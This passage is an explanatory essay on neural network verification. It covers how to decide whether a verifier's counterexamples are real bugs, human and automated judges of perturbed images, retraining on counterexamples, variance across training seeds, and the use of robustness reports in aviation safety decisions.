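| Confidence threshold of 80% | Verified | ε and τ | Any mistake with lower confidence |

With most of these properties, the expert would not have to look at the 6, but nobody would have checked whether the altered image looks like a 6. If the altered image were a clear 0, the relaxed top-2, affinity, ensemble-guided and confidence properties would give the same results, even though the network would have a bug.

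### Consulting a second network on every image

Requiring N(x′) ∈ E(x′) for every x′ in the ball would match the expert's condition more closely, because it compares the network with the ensemble on each altered image. The network could then label an altered image 6 only if E(x′) included 6.

Current tools make it awkward to write a property that matches expert judgment. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) complain that verification research still concentrates on local robustness, and that the standard format for writing properties cannot describe several networks at once. Their platform, CAISAR, can express properties of several networks and translate them for existing verifiers. One of their examples requires two networks' outputs to differ by no more than 0.125 on every valid input.

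Nobody seems to have used such a tool to check a classifier against an ensemble in this way. It would be slow, because the verifier would have to analyse nine or more extra networks. It would also report disagreements in which the ensemble is wrong and the network is right. The ensemble already missed many false positives without being attacked, and a verifier searching for its weak points would probably find many more errors. A person would then have to look at each image to tell whether the network or the ensemble was wrong.

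## Who should decide whether a counterexample is a bug?

The definition of a false positive assumes a single oracle, but real experts disagree, and asking them about thousands of images takes time. Researchers have relied on one person's judgment, panels of people, ensembles of classifiers and, in one study, partly on a vision-language model (a chatbot that also accepts images). Relying on one expert is simplest but hides disagreement. If a panel is used instead, somebody has to decide how much agreement is enough.

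### How the threshold changes the result

Suppose altering an image changes a network's label from 4 to 9, and of ten people shown the altered image, six see a 4 and four see a 9. If a label is acceptable when about 30% of people choose it, the threshold Afzal and colleagues used for their ensemble, both labels are acceptable and the counterexample is a false positive. If a label needs a majority, only 4 is acceptable and the counterexample is a true positive. If it needs 70%, which Tramèr and colleagues required before they counted a digit as changed, neither label is acceptable.

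The effect on a measured rate can be large. In another invented example, five judges look at 100 counterexamples and mark every label they would accept.

| Judges who accept the network's new label | Images | False positive rate if this many judges are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5% |
| 4 | 3 | 8% |
| 3 | 4 | 12% |
| 2 | 6 | 18% |
| 1 | 12 | 30% |
| 0 | 70 | – |

The same votes give a rate anywhere from 5% to 30%. A judge picked at random would give a rate of about 15% on average, but two judges with the same rate might still dismiss different images.

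A high threshold is safer when deciding whether to fix a network, because several people must then agree to excuse a mistake. It would be better to publish the whole table if the goal is to measure how often local robustness forbids a reasonable answer.

### People's judgments of generated test images

The largest studies of human judgment on a similar question come from software testing. Test input generators are programs that create images to make a classifier fail. They usually alter an image whose label is known and assume the label still applies. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked this assumption for five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations work through a generative model, and DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and moves its control points.

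Each generator produced 100 MNIST images and 100 SVHN images meant to show a 5, and all but DeepJanus produced 20 ImageNet images meant to show a pizza. The classifier gave every image some other label. Riccio and Tonella then recruited 220 people online. For each image, two people either chose a class or said that the image did not belong to the task, for example because it was not a handwritten digit. An image counted as valid if both chose a class. The table gives the share of valid images and, among those, the share that kept the original label.

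| Generator | MNIST valid | MNIST kept label | SVHN valid | SVHN kept label | ImageNet valid | ImageNet kept label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

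A readable image can still be useless as evidence of a bug. Most of Sinvad's SVHN images looked like house numbers, but hardly any still looked like a 5. An image that no longer looks like a 5 is not necessarily a false positive, because the classifier may have chosen a digit that is neither 5 nor the one the image now shows.

These rates don't apply to verifiers, because none of the generators limited the total change to an input as a perturbation budget does. DLFuzz, which adds slight noise, comes closest. Almost all of its MNIST images kept their label, but only half of its SVHN images did. The SVHN photographs are small and often include neighbouring digits, which may explain some of the loss. It is hard to tell, because Riccio and Tonella don't report how people labelled the unaltered seeds.

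Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran a similar study with 364 people and newer image generators, including the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. Adding up their results gives:

| Dataset | Images that changed the classifier's answer | Valid according to both people | Valid and kept the intended label |
|---|---|---|---|
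| MNIST | 338 | 203 | 103 |
| SVHN | 379 | 132 | 54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 351 | 173 | 84 |
| ImageNet (pizza and teddy bear) | 751 | 669 | 393 |
| Total | 1,819 | 1,177 | 634 |

Only 35% of the apparent failures were clearly failures of the classifier. The 642 images missing from the "valid" column include some on which the two people disagreed. Both studies excluded such images from their analysis, and in Riccio and Tonella's study they made up about a quarter to a third of each generator's SVHN images. Excluding them may be reasonable when comparing generators, but in a study of false positives it would remove many of the borderline images that matter most.

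### What affects people's answers

The answers people can choose from can affect how they judge an image. Bartoldson and colleagues' judges had to choose one of ten classes, even for an unrecognisable image. Riccio and Tonella avoided this by letting people reject the image. For ImageNet, they offered only four answers: pizza, the class the classifier had chosen, another real object, or no real object. Naming the classifier's answer may have led some people to see it in the picture. Maryam and colleagues hid it better by listing the eight classes the classifier chose most often for that kind of image. Like Riccio and Tonella, they allowed only one answer per image, even if several seemed acceptable.

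Seeing the original image can also influence a judge's answer. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a company that looks for faults in photographs of power equipment and had added artificial rain, fog and snow to its photographs. Two labellers compared each altered photograph with its source, which they needed in order to decide whether the alteration had preserved the scene. But someone deciding whether a counterexample is a false positive will probably look for a 4 in the altered image if they have just seen a clear 4 in the original.

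The same study shows why expertise matters. After about three hours of training, the two labellers still disagreed on about 13% of the images. They could spot unrealistic snow but could not reliably tell whether a cracked insulator still looked cracked. The company's experts therefore rechecked every image the labellers had passed.

Viewing time probably matters less for everyday objects, and it made little difference in Gaziv and colleagues' study. Ghobari and colleagues also used an older set of CIFAR-10 labels from people who had at most 200 milliseconds per image. Such a limit is useful for studying perception, but an engineer deciding whether to excuse a failure can look at an image for as long as necessary.

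Low resolution makes agreement harder. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two people agreed on the validity of 93% to 99% of each generator's MNIST images but only 68% to 76% of its SVHN images. Small images also have to be enlarged for display, and smoothing them in the process can hide the pixel changes people are supposed to judge.

### A blind protocol

These problems suggest a procedure in which the judges see neither the seed nor the network's answer:

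1. Before anyone looks at the images, the researchers fix the agreement threshold, the display size and any time limit.
2. They mix the counterexamples with unaltered seeds and with copies of the seeds that contain random noise of the same size. No judge sees two versions of the same image.
3. At least five people with the relevant expertise work separately. They mark every class they would accept, or say that no class fits.
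4. A program compares their answers with the network's label.
5. Some judges see a few of their images again on another day, to measure how consistent they are.

Checking the unaltered seeds helps explain the result. Suppose the panel accepts the network's new label for 11% of the counterexamples, and in 9% of cases would also accept that label for the unaltered seed. Most of the false positives would then come from images that were already ambiguous rather than from the perturbation.

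Afzal and colleagues' main experiment produced 5,551 counterexamples, which they considered too many for people to judge. At ten seconds per image, five people judging every image would need about 77 hours in total, which seems feasible for digits and everyday objects. Getting that much time from radiologists, for example, would be much harder, so automated judges are still useful.

### Automated validators

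Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs designed to detect invalid images, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder was trained only on the classifier's training images, it reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly. The program rejects any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

The two programs agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people found most of the images valid, so a rule that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged the same way. On DeepXplore's MNIST images, SelfOracle accepted all 18 images people rejected and rejected 60 of the 75 people accepted. People ignore a slightly grey background, but it differs from the training images, which all have black backgrounds.

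Even a perfect validator could not identify false positives, because it does not check which class an image shows. A clear 9 is valid whether the network classifies it as a 9 or a 4. Maryam and colleagues left automated validators out of their study partly for this reason.

Ghobari and colleagues' program, HiL-TV, asks a person for help. It compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures of similarity, and a small classifier uses these to predict whether the alteration is acceptable. When the classifier is unsure, a person labels some of the difficult images and the program retrains on the answers. The human effort needed depends on the target accuracy:

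| Images | Labelled by people for 96% accuracy | Labelled by people for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 19.5% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 82.1% |

These figures overstate the program's accuracy because Ghobari and colleagues took the "human" answers from existing labels, so that part of the work was always correct. At 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, all the errors were in the half of the images that the program decided alone, and it got about 8% of those wrong. The CIFAR-10 labels also recorded only whether an image showed a car, so an image of a cat that had come to look like a ship would have counted as acceptable.

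### Why an ensemble can excuse a real failure

Unlike a validator, an ensemble of classifiers predicts which class an image shows, but it misses a real bug if enough of its members make the same mistake as the tested network.

Suppose each of nine classifiers has a 5% chance of repeating the tested network's mistake, and three votes are enough to accept a label. If the classifiers err independently, at least three repeat the mistake on about 0.8% of images. If they all err on the same images, the figure is 5%, even though each classifier is just as accurate as before.

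Networks trained on the same images are unlikely to err independently, and an attack on one network often fools others. In Afzal and colleagues' MNIST ensemble, three of the nine networks also have the same architecture and differ only in how they were trained, and another three share a second architecture. Three networks of one design can therefore reach the threshold without support from any other design.

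Choosing classifiers with different architectures and training data should make them less likely to fail together. *Verification Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) goes further and uses a verifier to choose combinations of networks that are less likely to err on the same input, even when the image is altered. An ensemble chosen this way could be a better judge, but its members could still agree on a label that no person would accept.

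### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model is trained on far more than one small dataset, so it may make fewer of the same mistakes as the tested network. It can also list every label it rates as acceptable, not just the top-ranked one.

There is little evidence on how well language models judge counterexamples. GPT-4 was one of the four judges in Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 study, but current models are much more capable. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between a newer model and a panel of people on a verifier's counterexamples. Such a test should count the real bugs that the model dismisses separately from the false positives that it labels as bugs, since a model that called every counterexample a bug would have a high overall score. It should also vary the wording of the question, which may affect a model's answers as it does people's.

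Until someone runs that test, a sensible compromise is to have people check every image that an automated judge labels as not a bug. For the two networks that Afzal and colleagues checked by hand, people would have had to check 60 images instead of 1,310. Developers would still waste time investigating some false positives, but those errors would not hide a fault.

### Retraining on counterexamples

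Developers often add counterexamples to the training data, labelled with the seed's class, to teach the network not to repeat the mistake. This works for a true positive such as the 1 that the network reads as a 3. But if a 3 has turned into a clear 9, labelling it "3" teaches the network something false. If the image could be read as either digit, the label "3" is defensible, but it trains the network to reject a reasonable answer.

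Liu and Liu (2021), in *IADA*, propose asking an expert first. They call a counterexample a true adversary if the seed's label is still correct for it, and a false adversary if it is not. Their method, iterative adversarial data augmentation, repeats these steps during training:

1. A verifier finds the closest counterexample to a training example, within the perturbation budget.
2. The program decides whether to consult a person. It does so if the change is larger than a set distance, or if an ensemble considers the altered example meaningful.
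3. If the person can label the example, it joins the permanent training data, and the verifier can later search around it too.
4. Otherwise the example gets the seed's label, but only temporarily. The program deletes it before the next round of verification because the label may be wrong.

Both kinds of adversary are useful for training once they have the right label. True adversaries make the network more robust, and false ones teach it where the correct label changes.

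The strongest results come from a task in which a network predicts what a worker is doing, such as reaching or assembling, from 0.3 seconds of wrist movements. Liu (2023), in *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, compares three ways of training it:

| Training method | Accuracy after 500 passes through the data | Accuracy after 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.0% | 81.6% |
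| Adversarial training, always keeping the seed's label | 82.5% | 58.5% |
| IADA | 82.5% | 92.0% |

Liu attributes the collapse of adversarial training mainly to wrong labels. That is plausible because a small change in a wrist's path can turn one action into another. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because IADA also gained new examples by searching around the ones people had labelled.

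The benefit was smaller on MNIST. With 3,000 training images and a network of only 32 hidden neurons, IADA reached 89.6% accuracy and ordinary training reached 87.6%. Liu and Liu say that false adversaries are rare close to the original images, and adversarial training that kept the seed's label also improved accuracy. IADA took about 20 times as long as ordinary training on MNIST and about 100 times as long on the wrist movements.

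On MNIST, the program used only the distance rule to decide when to consult a person. This could miss many false positives, because a tiny change may be enough to make the network switch its label for an untidy 4 that could pass for a 9. The change would be too small to trigger a check, so the program would label the image "4" without asking anyone.

Even if the person were asked, they could give only one label. A panel's votes would work better. For the digit that six people read as a 4 and four as a 9, the training target could be 60% "4" and 40% "9". The network would then learn that the image is ambiguous.

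## How much weight should a verifier's report carry in a safety decision?

How much false positives matter depends on what the verifier's report is for. Tool developers use these reports to compare verifiers, researchers to compare networks, and engineers to find faults to fix. A safety team may also offer one as evidence that a whole system, such as an aircraft, is safe to operate.

When comparing verifiers, the gap between the property and expert judgment hardly matters. Every tool gets the same network, seeds and budget, and an image that could be a 0 or a 6 is still a valid counterexample to the property. The choice of benchmarks matters more. Alberti and colleagues point out that a tool may be unsuitable for some properties or network designs, so the annual competition measures only one aspect of its quality.

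When a verifier is used to find faults, a false positive mainly wastes time. At the rates Afzal and colleagues found by manual inspection, about nine in ten counterexamples would be worth investigating. Using verifiers to compare networks is riskier, because a network's verified accuracy can rise when it fails to respond to changes that people notice, as happened with one certified MNIST network.

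The gap matters most in a safety argument, where false positives could block an adequate network and a "verified" verdict could hide real mistakes. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain that a specification should cover the inputs a network will meet in operation. Nobody can define that set precisely, so researchers usually use small regions around seed images they already have instead, and these regions cover few new images.

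### The same training can give very different results

Random choices made during training also complicate comparisons between networks, a problem that has nothing to do with human judgment. A program generates these choices from a starting number called a training seed (unrelated to a seed image). Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in this number. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, then ran αβ-CROWN on the same 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with networks trained to detect frost in Mars photographs, using an accuracy threshold of 84%.

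| Dataset | ε | Average share of images verified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The MNIST networks had almost identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but the share of images verified differed by 83 points between the best and worst networks. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on improving verified robustness. The largest gains in those papers ranged from 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval.

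The frost result is less striking. With 100 images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 5 points between equally robust networks. At five of the six frost budgets the spread was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, so the networks may hardly have differed in robustness. The comparison with the 11 papers is also rough. Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained specifically for verified robustness may vary less. They also counted a timeout as a failure to verify, so some networks may have been harder to analyse rather than less robust.

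An obvious response is to train several networks and keep the best. Le and Cao advise against this, partly because a network that does well on one set of images may not do well on another. When they split the 100 images in half, the networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966 for MNIST but as little as 0.311 for frost. (If the frost networks hardly differed, a low correlation is what one would expect.)

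A network's proofs hold even if developers chose it because it scored best. But its score will probably overstate how well it would do on new images, so they should measure it again on images that played no part in the choice. They also need to rerun the verifier whenever they retrain, even if they change only the training seed.

### A classifier for taxiing aircraft

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh et al., 2024) applies verification to a prototype from Airbus. Airbus is testing classifiers that could help pilots watch for objects on the tarmac while taxiing. The prototype is a network with about 8,000 ReLUs that labels each 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image as Aircraft, Vehicle, Person or Negative (no object). The images came from cameras on 400 flights, and the network correctly classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%).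 Airbus does not intend to use this version on real aircraft.

The researchers used the verifier Marabou to check three kinds of change to the 1,145 correctly classified images:

- Noise lets every pixel vary separately by up to ε, as in the usual ℓ∞ ball.
- Brightness adds the same amount b to every pixel, where b lies between −β and β.
- Contrast multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed grey level by a factor c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

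Brightness and contrast each depend on a single number. To check them, Elboher and colleagues added a layer in front of the network that takes this number as input and produces the altered image, so Marabou could search over the number alone. They also avoided about 60% of the work by reusing results across budgets, since a counterexample at one budget also holds at any larger one, and a proof also holds at any smaller one.

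The last column below gives the rest of the 1,145 images, for which there was no verdict.

| Change | Budget | Verified | Violated | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | ε = 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 585 |
| Noise | ε = 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 302 |
| Brightness | β = 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 48 |
| Brightness | β = 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 48 |
| Contrast | γ = 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | γ = 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
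| Contrast | γ = 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, because weather and time of day are hard to predict, while better cameras and noise reduction can remove some noise. But the three budgets are not equivalent. Adding 0.1 to every pixel is one of the changes that a noise budget of 0.1 allows, so noise was bound to produce at least as many violations. The verifier also finds the noise in a counterexample by searching over 1,024 pixels, and a camera sensor would be very unlikely to produce the same pattern by chance. The 829 violations therefore don't mean that ordinary sensor noise would make the network misread 829 images.

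The published results only count violations. For a safety decision, their biggest omission is which classes the network confused. Most of the 325 violations at ε = 0.05 could be vehicles that the network labelled as aircraft, or people that it labelled as nothing.

### Unequal costs

Those two mistakes would have very different consequences if the system warned the pilot about any object. The figures below are invented to show the scale of the difference.

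| What is on the tarmac | Network's label | Likely effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Aircraft | The pilot still gets a warning | 0 |
| Nothing | Person | The aircraft stops for no reason | 1 |
| Person | Negative | The pilot gets no warning | 1,000 |

Verification can account for such differences. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines a cost matrix C, in which the entry for a pair of classes is the harm done when an attack makes the model mistake the first for the second. In the simplest version, every entry is 0 or 1. A seed passes if the lower bound on its margin against every label with a cost of 1 is at least zero, regardless of the other labels.

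Suppose the seed shows a person, and the lower bounds on the margin are −0.2 against Aircraft, −0.1 against Vehicle and 0.3 against Negative. These bounds don't prove local robustness, because Aircraft or Vehicle might score higher than Person. But if only classifying a person as Negative has a cost of 1, the seed passes, because the bound against Negative is positive. With more detailed costs, the paper uses an average cost per example instead of pass or fail.

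A cost matrix improves on Leino and Fredrikson's groups of similar labels in one way, because it can weight the two directions of error differently. A group containing Person and Negative would allow a missed person as well as a needless stop. The matrix represents how much harm a mistake would do, but it can't identify false positives because it depends on the seed's class, not on what the altered image looks like.

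### Should reviewers discount plausible labels?

Some counterexamples arguably deserve less weight. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) sets an entry in the cost matrix to zero when an attacker would have no significant incentive to cause that misclassification. The same reasoning could extend to ambiguous images. If a careful person could read an image as either a 0 or a 6, whoever relies on the answer should already be prepared for both. An attacker who can only switch between those two labels seems to gain little.

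The weight a verifier's report should carry depends on what the label is used for. If the digit is the first in a payment of 100 or 700, an attacker who can make the classifier read it as either 1 or 7 will choose the one that pays more. A human clerk might also misread the digit, but not every time in the attacker's favour.

Ambiguity is more dangerous when one of the labels is costly to miss. Suppose a dark shape on the tarmac has a 10% chance of being a person and is otherwise a shadow. An expert might accept both Person and Negative, so a counterexample labelled Negative would be a false positive. But with the costs in the table above, answering Negative has an expected cost of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and answering Person has an expected cost of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If p is the probability that the shape is a person, Person is the better answer whenever

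1,000p > 1 − p,

which means whenever p is greater than about 0.1%. Negative is a reasonable description of the image and a terrible basis for deciding whether to keep moving.

The contrast test shows a related problem. At γ = 0.9, the factor c can be as low as 0.1, so a person who was 0.4 brighter than the background may end up only 0.04 brighter. A reviewer who can't see anyone in the altered image would accept Negative, but safety depends on the scene, and in real fog the person would still be there. Diochnos and colleagues' corrupted-instance definition is a better guide here because it compares the network's output with the label of the original image. Retraining the classifier may not help if the image contains too little information. The aircraft might need radar or a lower taxiing speed, or the classifier might need an "uncertain" output.

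Reviewers may also have reasons to excuse the network's errors. An engineer who has to fix every true positive before a deadline will find it easier to see a second plausible label, and the definition of a false positive doesn't prevent this. Blind judging helps, especially if the judges don't work for the team that built the network. It also helps to decide how serious each kind of misclassification is before anyone sees the counterexamples, since an engineer could otherwise decide afterwards that an inconvenient one is harmless.

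Dismissed counterexamples also need their own line in the report. Suppose a verifier proves 600 of 1,000 seeds, finds counterexamples for 300 and leaves 100 undecided. If reviewers excuse 60 of the counterexamples, it would be wrong to report 660 successes. The 60 seeds should count as unresolved until the verifier has checked a suitable replacement property. (When Afzal and colleagues did this, few verdicts changed.)

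### From a wrong label to an accident

A misclassification is a wrong answer from one component, and it may or may not make the whole system fail. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a car that brakes automatically. A network detects objects in the camera images, and a controller uses its output to operate the car. Researchers can't write down what it means to recognise a pedestrian, but they can write down what the car has to do. While it is moving, its distance from every object must stay above some minimum Δ:

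always [car moving ⇒ distance to object > Δ].

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second when a stationary obstacle comes into view 40 metres ahead. Braking takes 25 metres, and Δ is 5 metres, so the car can travel another 10 metres, or half a second, before it must start braking. If the camera takes 20 pictures a second, the system can tolerate a few misread images, but if it misreads the first ten in a row it will break the rule.

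The probability of ten mistakes in a row depends on their cause. If the network misreads each image independently with a probability of 10%, the chance is one in ten billion. If the cause is dirt on the lens that affects every image in the same way, the chance could be close to 10%. Checking the local robustness of single images doesn't distinguish these cases. A system can also fail without any counterexample, because the brakes are worn or the network was wrong about the unaltered image. The runway study left out the 197 test images that the network already misclassified, but a safety team would have to consider them.

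Seshia and colleagues warn that "not all misclassifications are equally important" and want researchers to connect the network's errors to requirements on the whole system. Some of them had already worked backwards from a requirement on the whole car to the camera images most likely to matter. Engineers can use this method to decide where to look for counterexamples, but it does not produce a complete specification for the network. Seshia and colleagues also propose semantic robustness, which compares similar scenes instead of similar pixels. A program describes a scene by its road, vehicles and pedestrians, then renders it as an image. The network should produce similar outputs for similar scenes. Because the description records what is in the scene, nobody has to guess the correct label from the image, but the result is useful only if the rendering is realistic.

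A verifier's report is easier to relate to safety when the network's output is a physical quantity. Wu and colleagues also tested VeriX on a network that estimates how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway. The estimate must stay accurate enough for safe taxiing. If the controller can cope with an error of one metre, for example, a verifier can check that no small change to the image moves the estimate by more than one metre minus any error on the original image.

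Counterexamples are easier still to judge when the inputs are also physical quantities. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a collision-avoidance network whose inputs include the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft. Its engineers wrote nine properties, one of which is that the network must not report that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A violation is a fault by the engineers' own standard, so no one needs to look at a picture to decide whether it is a bug.

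Even a suitable property can change meaning if the verifier checks the network without the rest of the program. Alberti and colleagues note that programs often rescale an image before passing it to the network, and the file the verifier reads may omit this step. Suppose the program divides every pixel value by 0.25. A budget of 0.05 on the rescaled values then allows a change of only 0.0125 in the original image, a quarter of what a reader of the report might assume.

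### What standards and regulators ask for

The main international standard on this subject, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), sets out a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods that prove robustness properties of neural networks. A catalogue summary of the standard lists the possible outcomes as proofs, counterexamples and inconclusive results, which correspond to a verifier's three verdicts. According to the same summary, formal methods should complement statistical testing, not replace it.

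Several ISO/IEC clause titles are relevant to the gap between the property and expert judgment. Some design clauses deal with identifying the features a network recognises and checking separability. Some verification clauses deal with covering parts of the input domain and measuring the impact of a perturbation. Neither these titles nor the official abstract includes a requirement to justify the perturbation set, which defines which changes to check and how large they may be. This is only weak evidence that no such requirement exists, since it could easily be inside a clause with a general title.

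The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved from guidance towards regulation. Its concept paper on machine learning covers Level 1 applications, which assist people, and Level 2 applications, in which people and AI systems work together. A classifier that only warned a pilot about objects would probably belong to Level 1. The guidance sets objectives, and developers choose the tools to meet them. Under the guidance, developers should also define the conditions in which the system will operate, which are a natural starting point for choosing perturbations.

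EASA followed this in November 2025 with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* adds that the framework includes technical robustness and that the amount of assurance required depends on a system's effect on safety. These outlines do not settle whether a developer must justify a perturbation set.

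A safety team should justify the perturbation budget it chooses. The budgets in the runway study are round numbers, with no stated link to the conditions in the flight recordings. To make a stronger argument, the team would first measure how much brightness, contrast and sensor noise vary at the airports where the aircraft will operate. People would then look at images altered by the largest measured amounts to check whether the objects are still recognisable. If they are, it is reasonable to require the network to keep the original label. If a person in the image is no longer visible, the team has found a limit of the camera and has to show how the rest of the aircraft would prevent a collision.
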